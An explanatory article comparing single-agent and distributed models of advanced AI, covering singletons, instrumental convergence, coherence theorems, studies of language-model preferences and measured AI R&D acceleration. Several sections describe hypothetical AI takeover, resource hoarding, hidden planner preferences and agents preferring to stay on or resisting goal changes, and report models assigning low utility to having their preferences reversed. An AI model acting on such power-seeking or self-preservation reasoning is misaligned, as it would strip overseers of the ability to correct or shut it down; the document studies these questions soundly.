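# Single-agent and distributed models of advanced AI development

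## What the two kinds of model claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people do, and superintelligence is AI that far outdoes people at it. Anyone who thinks ahead about such systems has to simplify, and most writers do so in one of two ways. In a single-agent model, one goal-seeking AI system is the actor that matters, and the rest of the world (its developer, other AI systems, governments, markets) is its environment. In a distributed model, capability, goals or power are spread across many AI systems, firms and institutions that react to one another.

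Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts arguments about AI by their unstated assumptions, describes how the choice of model affects what one would do now. If a single AI will end up making all the decisions, getting its values right might be the only problem that needs solving. If there will be many powerful AIs, it may matter more to build institutions that give them and people a continuing reason to cooperate.

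### What a model is for

A model leaves things out on purpose, but it misleads if it leaves out whatever drives the result.

In a blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a description is only good or bad for a purpose. He used the example of a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy the recoil takes. Its colour is irrelevant to that, but it matters when you are deciding whether the hammer would look good on a wall, and then you can ignore the recoil.

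One AI with one goal is a reasonable simplification for asking what a system with that goal would try to do if nobody could stop it. It is a bad one for asking how much an AI could earn, because pay depends on who else wants the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist on the other side of the debate, discussed this very case in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI that needs money could do easy paid work with a little of its computing power and spend the rest on research. Hanson, Yudkowsky expected, would ask why many other AIs weren't bidding for the same jobs and driving the pay down. Yudkowsky turned this into a rule: when an argument takes for granted that one AI has pulled far ahead, try it again with many AIs of roughly equal ability. (He had doubts about how useful the rule was, since he did expect one AI to pull far ahead.)

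Distributed models need a similar check, because they go wrong if one actor is strong enough to ignore the others or if the supposedly separate actors are copies that act together.

### Agents, goals and singletons

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve a goal, and the goal is whatever outcome those choices steer towards. Neither word implies feelings or consciousness. The statistician I. J. Good illustrated this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), observing that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. "Actor" is a looser word for any party whose choices make a difference, whether a person, a firm, a state or an AI.

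Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The term doesn't specify how long this takes or whether it happens in one system or across a whole industry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A moral code would also qualify if everyone adopted it and it was strict enough to coordinate what the whole world did.

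A singleton in this sense can contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Many writers on AI use the word more narrowly. Hoffman uses it to mean one superintelligent agent that controls everything, which excludes the world republic. Bostrom's definition also covers parliaments, but readers who move between the two usages can easily conclude that he predicted a single ruling machine.

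"Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe outcomes. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay on how likely each outcome is, calls a scenario unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. A more general definition counts the actors, whether AIs, governments or coalitions, that hold decisive power, meaning a say over the long-run outcome that nobody else can take away. An outcome is unipolar if one actor has such power and multipolar if several do. This definition is more useful because a world with a million superintelligent machines, all commanded by one government, is unipolar in the ways that matter to the people living in it.

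### Four things to count

"One AI or many?" sounds like a single question, but there are at least four numbers it could be asking for:

- **Developers:** how many organisations can build the most capable systems?
- **Systems:** how many AI systems are running?
- **Goals:** how many distinct goals do those systems pursue?
- **Power:** how many actors hold decisive power?

Suppose that one company has built the most capable model in the world and that no rival is close. It runs 10,000 instances of the model for several thousand customers. (An instance is one running copy, with its own task and memory.)

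The number of developers is one, and that is the only easy answer of the four.

The 10,000 instances can be counted as one system or as many, depending on the purpose. They all run on the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. A safety tester who finds a flaw in one instance should therefore expect to find it in all of them, and can treat them as one system. Someone who wants to know how much work gets done in a day would count 10,000. If a customer puts fifty instances on one project with shared notes, it seems fair to call that team a single system too. Good noticed the problem before any such machine existed, writing that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...".

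Goals are harder to count. One instance might be negotiating freight rates for a shipping firm, trying to raise the price, while another tries to lower it for the firm's customer. If we go by tasks, there are thousands of goals, and some of them conflict. But the same training produced all 10,000 instances. If it left them all with some preference that shows whenever the task allows, such as keeping this model in service, then they share a goal despite their different tasks and have a reason to help each other. We need evidence about how the instances behave to tell whether they share such a goal, because the number of instances doesn't settle it.

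Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. That may be right, but instances with the same weights don't necessarily have the same utility function. If two instances each want their own customer to win, their goals are opposed even though their design is the same.

The company is rich, but it needs electricity, chips and a bank, and it operates under a government that can tax it, regulate it or seize its data centres. A handful of states still hold decisive power, so the world is multipolar even though it has only one leading developer.

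The numbers can also change separately. If four rivals catch up, there are five leading developers, but the states are as powerful as before. If the government takes over the company and uses the 10,000 instances to cripple every other country's defences, the number of power-holders falls to one while the number of systems stays the same. If the instances turn out to share a goal and begin to act on it together, they may or may not be able to defeat everyone who would object.

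Arguments about AI often use one of these numbers to draw a conclusion about another. "Several labs are level, so nobody will take over" draws a conclusion about power from the number of developers. "They are all copies of one model, so they will act as one" draws a conclusion about goals from the number of systems. Either conclusion might be true, but each needs support beyond the number itself.

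### How the question developed

Good's 1962 essay already described both kinds of model. Good expected people to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. "Explosive" progress in science would follow. Good also supposed that there would be several such machines. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join into one. Good thought there should eventually be only one machine, under United Nations control, because several might conflict. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

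The better-known version appeared three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In this argument, one machine is enough to start the process, and the summit conference plays no part.

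Bostrom's note on the singleton moved the discussion from the machine to the world around it. Bostrom listed problems that a singleton could solve but a world of independent powers might never solve, among them arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone wanted. The risk is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no healthier neighbour to invade it, overtake it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

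In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog over whether one AI project could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky separated two questions that had been conflated: whether the potential for such an AI exists, and whether that potential is centralised. This clarified the disagreement, because Hanson was willing to grant that a mind could be vastly more powerful than a human one, but expected the world to get there through many small improvements that people share.

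The engineer Eric Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes very advanced AI as a large collection of services with no single agent behind them.

By 2025 and 2026 developers were connecting AI agents to one another in large numbers, which raised the question again in a more practical form. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where humans may only watch, opened in early 2026. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, a newsletter essay by Jang, reports that over a million agents registered within days. It connects the site with "patchwork AGI", the idea that general capability could arise from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The number of registrations is at best a rough guide to how many systems were running, and it doesn't show how many goals they had.

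### One god or many

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses "AI monotheism" for futures in which one AGI controls everything, and "AI polytheism" for futures in which large numbers of AIs, unequal but roughly comparable in power, coexist for a long time. Polytheistic futures range from an oligopoly of a few AIs, whose moves could be analysed with game theory, to a "fully diluted" world with so many AIs that the tools of economics and evolutionary biology fit better.

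The two models have different implications for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Under monotheism, there is only one attempt. If the winning team gets it wrong, it doesn't matter whether the runner-up would have got it right, so every team faces a sharp trade-off between being careful and being first. Under polytheism, a flawed system soon has better successors, and a team that comes second loses some market share. One rogue AI is also survivable, provided attack is not much easier than defence and enough of the other AIs are sound.

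Millidge supports the case for repeated attempts with recent history. If alignment researchers in 2015 had needed to align GPT-4 on the first try, without having seen it or anything like it, they would almost certainly have failed. Instead, a few years of trial and error on earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. This is a fair point about how engineering problems get solved, but all that practice was on systems too weak to take over anything. Someone who expects a singleton will answer that the first system strong enough to take over would allow no second try.

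Polytheism has its own danger, because competition may select against good goals. An AI that spends part of its resources on helping people will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth. Over time, helpful AIs could become a small minority, even if all the AIs started out helpful.

Wealth, such as shares or land, also depends on many independent parties respecting property. Under a singleton, people would keep only what the singleton let them keep. Millidge points out that much writing on the economics of a world with AGI therefore assumes polytheism, often implicitly.

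Millidge leans weakly towards many AIs, and calls confident prediction here foolhardy. A lot depends on how far ahead the leader is, how quickly an AI can improve itself, and whether the others unite against the leader. In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren Millidge, 2026), Millidge says there is a big gap between "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody", so a leader stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than a coalition of them.

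A god is one being with one will and supreme power, so the religious metaphor of "monotheism" combines three separate claims, that there will be one system, one goal and one power-holder. Mixed cases fit badly. In one possible outcome of the scenario *AI 2027*, as Millidge retells it, the leading American AI makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and the two split the world. Millidge classes this as monotheism, which is correct if the deal makes the pair a single decision-maker, as Bostrom's definition allows. If either AI can still withdraw, the result is an oligopoly of two. Bostrom's world republic, in which millions of AIs work under an elected government, has no obvious place in the scheme.

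In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam draws a similar distinction but treats it as a choice about where safety should come from. In the "Singleton" future it comes from trustworthy people designing one AI flawlessly, and in the "Plural" future from giving almost everyone access to powerful AI. Access is unreliable, though, because the company with 10,000 instances can cut off any of the thousands of customers it serves.

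The number of leading developers is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is weak evidence about the other three. Millidge recalls that expectations of a single ruling AI were strongest in the field's earliest days and again when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors. Now that several labs are nearly level, more people argue for or assume a world of many AIs. But the monotheistic view also predicts a close race until one developer pulls far ahead.

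## The idealised goal-seeking agent

The agent in single-agent models is usually an expected utility maximiser. This idealised agent scores outcomes with a utility function and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted total. If P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

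where the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose an AI runs a delivery firm, and its utility is the number of parcels that arrive this week. The usual routes will deliver 900 for certain. An untried plan has a 50% chance of delivering 2,000 and a 50% chance of delivering none, so its expected utility is 1,000, and the AI takes the gamble. If its utility were the square root of the number of parcels, the usual routes would score 30 and the gamble about 22, so the AI would choose the usual routes. A utility function can therefore include caution, or anything else that somebody manages to write into it, but the AI gives no weight to whatever the function leaves out, such as whether the drivers sleep.

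The idealisation usually comes with two more assumptions, one of which is that the goal is stable. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve the final ones. Danaher takes Bostrom to suppose that a superintelligent AI *could* have final goals that stay fixed and override everything else. This claim is about what somebody could program and leaves open what present-day training produces.

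The other assumption is that one plan covers everything the agent does. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for how to act in every situation it might meet, and judges that policy as a whole. The delivery AI might spend all of Monday buying vans and deliver nothing, because that raises total deliveries for the week. An agent like this has one goal no matter how many machines it runs on.

### From a goal to power-seeking

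Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even an AI with a harmless goal would be harmful unless its designers took great care, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever their goals. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns, for example, because not doing so would interfere with their other plans, not because they feel an urge to.

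With its unstated assumptions written in, Bostrom's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI will be an agent with stable final goals.
2. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. For a wide range of final goals and situations, the same few means raise the chance of success. (This is the instrumental convergence thesis.)
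4. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to notice these means and use them.
5. People need some of the same resources, and they might switch the agent off or change its goals.
6. The agent is powerful enough to get its way.
7. So even an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, take resources and control away from people.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It undermines the hope that a clever enough machine would also become wise, but it gives no reason to think that bad goals are likely.

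The argument relies more on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to achieve it if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it puts no value on survival itself. It is also more likely to achieve the goal if it still has the goal, so it has a reason to resist having it changed. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with almost any project. Even an agent with a modest goal may have a use for more resources. An AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could use them to keep checking that there really are 32, and it would carry on for as long as nothing else had a higher expected utility.

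An agent with randomly chosen goals will usually prefer not to be switched off, because staying on keeps more options open. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given random utilities, each is equally likely to rank highest, so three-quarters of the possible agents would rather stay on. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, 99% would. But developers don't pick goals at random. If they train a system to rank "off when asked" above everything else, they get one of the remaining 1%, and the calculation doesn't show how hard that training is.

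Bostrom also lists exceptions, many of which involve other agents. An agent might change its own final goals to earn others' trust, for instance by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting its partners verify the change. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. An agent that arrives late may find that its competitors have already taken everything worth having. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion, that the AI would expand through space without limit, concerns a superintelligent singleton with no serious rivals. Rivals complicate the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

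An agent's reasons to survive and keep its goals seem to apply in a world of many AIs too. Its reasons to expand without limit don't apply as easily, since other agents can punish expansion or reward restraint. But other agents can also make expansion more urgent, because an agent with enemies needs reserves.

Survival also means something different for software, because an agent that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy so long as something with the same goal carries on. If 10,000 instances of a model did share a final goal, shutting down one might matter very little to the rest.

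### The coherence argument

All of this assumes an agent that has stable goals and plans well to achieve them. One traditional reason to expect such agents is that an agent without these traits would needlessly lose things it values.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap anything for something they like better. They start with B. A trader sells them A for B and $1, then C for A and $1, then B for C and $1. They now have B again and are $3 poorer. The trader can repeat these swaps and take another $3 each round, which philosophers call a money pump.

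The coherence argument generalises from such cases. Its first premise is that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed. Its second premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent won't do that. The conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent will look like an expected utility maximiser.

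People who make this argument often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
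- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with X as one of the prizes to the same lottery with Y in its place.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The person in the money pump has intransitive preferences, but loses money only if a trader exploits them. Bostrom made this point about inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can exploit with a set of bets. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies alone, and it saves the effort of removing them. This suggests that the pressure towards consistency depends on which other agents an agent deals with. An AI that constantly trades with thousands of other AIs will meet plenty that would try to exploit its inconsistencies. One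 that has defeated all its rivals won't meet any, though it could still waste resources by working against itself.

### What the theorems prove

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. If a utility function can score whole histories of actions, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives one point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, given everything that has happened so far, and zero points otherwise. Similarly, the person who keeps paying to swap items in a circle might value a history with many swaps. So "this system maximises expected utility" rules out no behaviour, and we can't infer from it that the system will seek power or even that it has goals in the ordinary sense.

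Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thought it missed that calling a system a utility maximiser can be informative. It is informative if it predicts the system's behaviour better, or more briefly, than a description of its mechanism. This isn't true of the twitching robot, whose utility function is just a long list of its twitches, but it is true of a chess program, because "it is trying to win" briefly predicts much of what the program does.

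*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) rules out the trick by putting value only on the state of the world at some final time. An agent that ends up with B and $3 less, when it could have had B and kept all its money, then can't be maximising any utility function that favours having more money. But this restriction assumes that the agent cares about how things turn out, and Shah asked why we should expect that.

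One possible answer is that training discourages incoherence. Developers often reward an AI for results, such as code that passes its tests, and a system that keeps undoing its own work gets fewer of them. This seems like common sense about how people build AI, and it may well be right, but it is not a theorem. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a more modest version of the coherence argument along related lines. In this version, incoherent behaviour can remain possible, as long as its disadvantages make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others and so push systems towards pursuing goals.

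The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first step of the coherence argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions to a formula but doesn't mention losing money, so anyone who wants to show that breaking the conditions is costly needs a separate argument for each.

Thornley concentrated on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a nursing job in Leeds and a teaching job in Cardiff. If they are exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year for either job should make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. A trader could apparently exploit this by offering to swap their Leeds job for the Cardiff one, and then to swap back at £100 a year less. They might accept both offers and end up in their original job on lower pay.

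Agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from pointless losses by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Following this rule never requires them to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they can think ahead. An agent can therefore avoid pointless losses without being an expected utility maximiser, since expected utility maximisers must have complete preferences.

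Critics reply that an agent with this rule hardly differs from a maximiser. That is fair if the agent has only one gap, but it could have thousands. The difference might also matter for safety, because an AI with a gap between "shut down at noon" and "shut down this evening" has no clear reason to give up resources for either, whereas a maximiser will give up some for whichever it ranks higher.

### From tools to agents

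People could choose to build tools instead of agents. A tool, in this sense, answers questions or suggests plans, and a person decides what to do with the output. The best-known reply, from the essayist Gwern Branwen, is that tools will tend to become agents because agents are more useful.

Branwen's first reason is speed. If a program recommends prices for 50,000 products every hour and a manager has to approve each one, the approvals will cause delays, and a competitor that lets the program set the prices will react faster. His other reason is that a system that can choose which experiment to run, which page to read next or which calculation to spend more time on will often learn more than one that waits for a person to give it data. Being able to act makes it better at thinking, so even a customer who only wanted good answers might prefer the agent.

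This argument relies on a distributed model. Firms adopt agents because other firms might. A single cautious developer with no competitors could stick with tools, even though they are somewhat less convenient. The rush to connect AI agents to one another in 2025 and 2026 fits Branwen's prediction well.

The agents that customers want differ from the idealised one. A manufacturer wants a purchasing agent that buys steel within a budget and then stops, and would reject one that went on to buy things it hadn't asked for. Competition rewards systems that finish long tasks with little supervision, which requires steady pursuit of a goal for the length of the task. But it doesn't obviously reward a goal that outlasts the task and overrides the customer's instructions. Such a goal might still arise by accident in training, and whether it does depends on the particular system.

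### The parts of an agent

An agent needs at least a goal, some awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. People have all four together, but software can have some without the others.

Suppose a hospital automates its purchasing. Managers write down the goal of never running out of essential drugs. A database tracks stock and deliveries. A language model reads both and proposes orders, and an ordinary program sends them to suppliers. The language model plans, but it might have no goal of its own, just as a map app can find a route to the airport without having the goal of getting there. The system as a whole is still an agent, because it chooses actions that serve a goal.

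Chess programs are a useful test of the power-seeking argument because they have long been far better than people at chess, plan very well, and have something like a goal. But an ordinary chess program doesn't try to shut down other programs to free up memory, even though more memory could help it win. It represents only a board and pieces, and its only actions are chess moves, so it has no way to consider taking over a computer. The argument therefore requires an agent that is aware of the wider world and can act in it.

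The problem remains even when the parts are separated. For example, the language model might conclude that the surest way never to run out of a drug is to buy the region's whole supply. Hoarding is a convergent means, and it can appear in a plan even if the planner has no goals of its own. The managers would probably notice the hoarding, but they would find it harder to notice a planner's hidden preference, such as one for suppliers that use the same model, because each order might look reasonable.

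Splitting an agent into parts creates places to check it. Someone can read the written goal, inspect the plan before anything happens, or limit what the ordering program can spend. But the checks take time and some information is lost between the parts, so the pressure that turns tools into agents also works against splitting them up. Drexler's objection to treating advanced AI as a mind starts from this kind of separation. A group such as a firm may also be an agent in its own right, which raises further questions about who holds the goal.

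### Do current models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how well large language models fit the expected utility picture. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two descriptions at a time and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B".

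Because models don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the two means are equal, the formula gives 50%. If they differ by one unit of the combined spread, it gives about 84%. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched a model's answers, and then checked how well these predicted answers they had held back. The larger the model, the better the predictions.

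They also counted cycles like the one in the money pump. Choosing between each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

The researchers also tested for more specific features of a maximiser. If a model gives one outcome a utility of 10 and another a utility of 0, it should value a fair coin flip between them at 5, and larger models came closer to this. In 20 small scenarios, larger models also more consistently valued a starting point according to where it was likely to lead, for instance to a good ending 70% of the time or only 20%. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests the models were drawing on what they had learned about causes and effects.

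A model's stated preferences may not guide its behaviour, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, which is well above chance but below the 100% expected of an ideal maximiser.

Models of all sizes gave moderately high utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power without coercion, but most larger models gave low utility to outcomes that involved coercive power. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongly held preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument that agents tend to preserve their goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models resist such changes in practice.

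One study found that models' utilities became more alike as the models grew, even across model families. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is responsible. If so, five rival companies could produce models with fewer than five distinct sets of preferences.

The method, as well as the sample size, limits the conclusion. Each answer was a single letter about a hypothetical event. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always replied "A" would look indifferent between the outcomes when in fact its answers didn't depend on the question. Besides ranking outcomes consistently, the idealised agent must also carry out a long plan without straying from it.

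### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied that other ingredient. They asked whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by being erratic, and they separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 0. A scale that reads 2 kg too heavy half the time and 2 kg too light the other half has a bias² of 0 and a variance of 4. Their total error is the same, but only the first is wrong in a predictable direction. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

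The researchers gave models science and general knowledge questions, real programming problems and a set of questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent.

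The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models were better at both aiming for the right point and staying on course, but their aim improved faster with size.

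The idea behind this work came from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote it. The essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein had one group of people rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another rank them by coherence. The entities judged smarter were also judged less coherent. This is weak evidence, since a university does far more things than an ant and so gives observers far more chances to spot a contradiction.

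Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for tasks like the ones they used, which had a right answer and where training rewarded something close to it. They acknowledge that this could change if developers reward the wrong thing. More capable models would then get better at pursuing the wrong target, and bias would make up most of the error. The power-seeking argument is about this case. Error-incoherence is also a share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls. A system that fails rarely and erratically may be very good at achieving its aims the rest of the time.

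The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter and still stray from its task during an hour of work, as people do.

Erratic errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of it, but bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent a payment can't go back and average over other attempts. Where averaging is possible, a team of copies will be more consistent than a single copy but will still make the errors they all share.

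## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

If one AI project overtook everyone else combined, the single-agent model would be a fair picture of what came next, however many developers there had been before. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. AI systems speed up research on AI.
2. The gains compound, because each better system speeds up the work on the next one.
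3. The gains stay inside the project that made them.
4. The resulting lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others.

The conclusion that one project could outrun the rest of the world depends on all four premises. If the gains compound but spread to other developers, the whole industry speeds up. If the project keeps the gains to itself but its lead never becomes decisive, it ends up as a very rich company.

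*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Robin Hanson's description of the most extreme version of this scenario. In it, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved AI quickly finds several more. Within days to months, the AI is better than everyone else put together at stealing resources or at innovating, and it takes over the world. Hanson thought this sounded like the plot of a super-villain comic. The candidates in 2026 are some of the best-funded companies in the world, so a leader would have much less ground to make up than Hanson's small team, but its rivals are large too.

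### AI that speeds up AI research

There is now direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least at one company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

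The public version of this estimate uses an internal variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

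METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

Outsiders can't check most of this, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence is also weaker because it leaves out unreleased models, which rule out the view that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos came out, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view.

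Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

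Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers would therefore have to get four to nine times as much done to make methods improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power. If that is right, AI is already changing the work inside the company far more than the headline figure suggests.

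### Whether the gains compound

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one arrive sooner. A project that doubles its speed once and then stays at that speed does not meet this condition. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats such acceleration as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve AI.

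Suppose an AI's ability takes 12 months to double. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. The total never exceeds 60 months, so in this model the AI becomes infinitely able within five years. In practice it would reach some physical limit first. If each doubling instead takes 120% as long as the last, progress keeps slowing down. The disagreement is about whether each doubling would take less time than the last, and for how long that would continue.

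Better AI shortens the time each advance takes by supplying more research labour, but the easy discoveries are made first, so later ones take longer. Cotra notes that a company moving at twice its old pace also uses up easy discoveries twice as fast, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimated increase in researchers' output to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

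Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of candidate bottlenecks. The most plausible one is computing power for experiments. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a hundred times as much research labour with the same computing power makes methods improve only ten times as fast. The rule may overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that extra thought can always make up for fewer experiments, and the value of some ideas might only become clear in a very large training run.

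Progress can also compound across an industry, rather than inside one project. J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, described how in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. When AI starts to work, people notice and bring money and talent to the field, and the results attract more money. Aviation grew this way after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aircraft in France. This loop has been running in AI for years, and it speeds up the whole industry.

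Yudkowsky's best evidence for high returns is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share a basic brain plan and a fairly recent common ancestor, but only humans have reached the Moon. This difference doesn't seem to have required a fundamental redesign or ever larger amounts of time, so modest improvements to a mind can apparently produce enormous differences in power.

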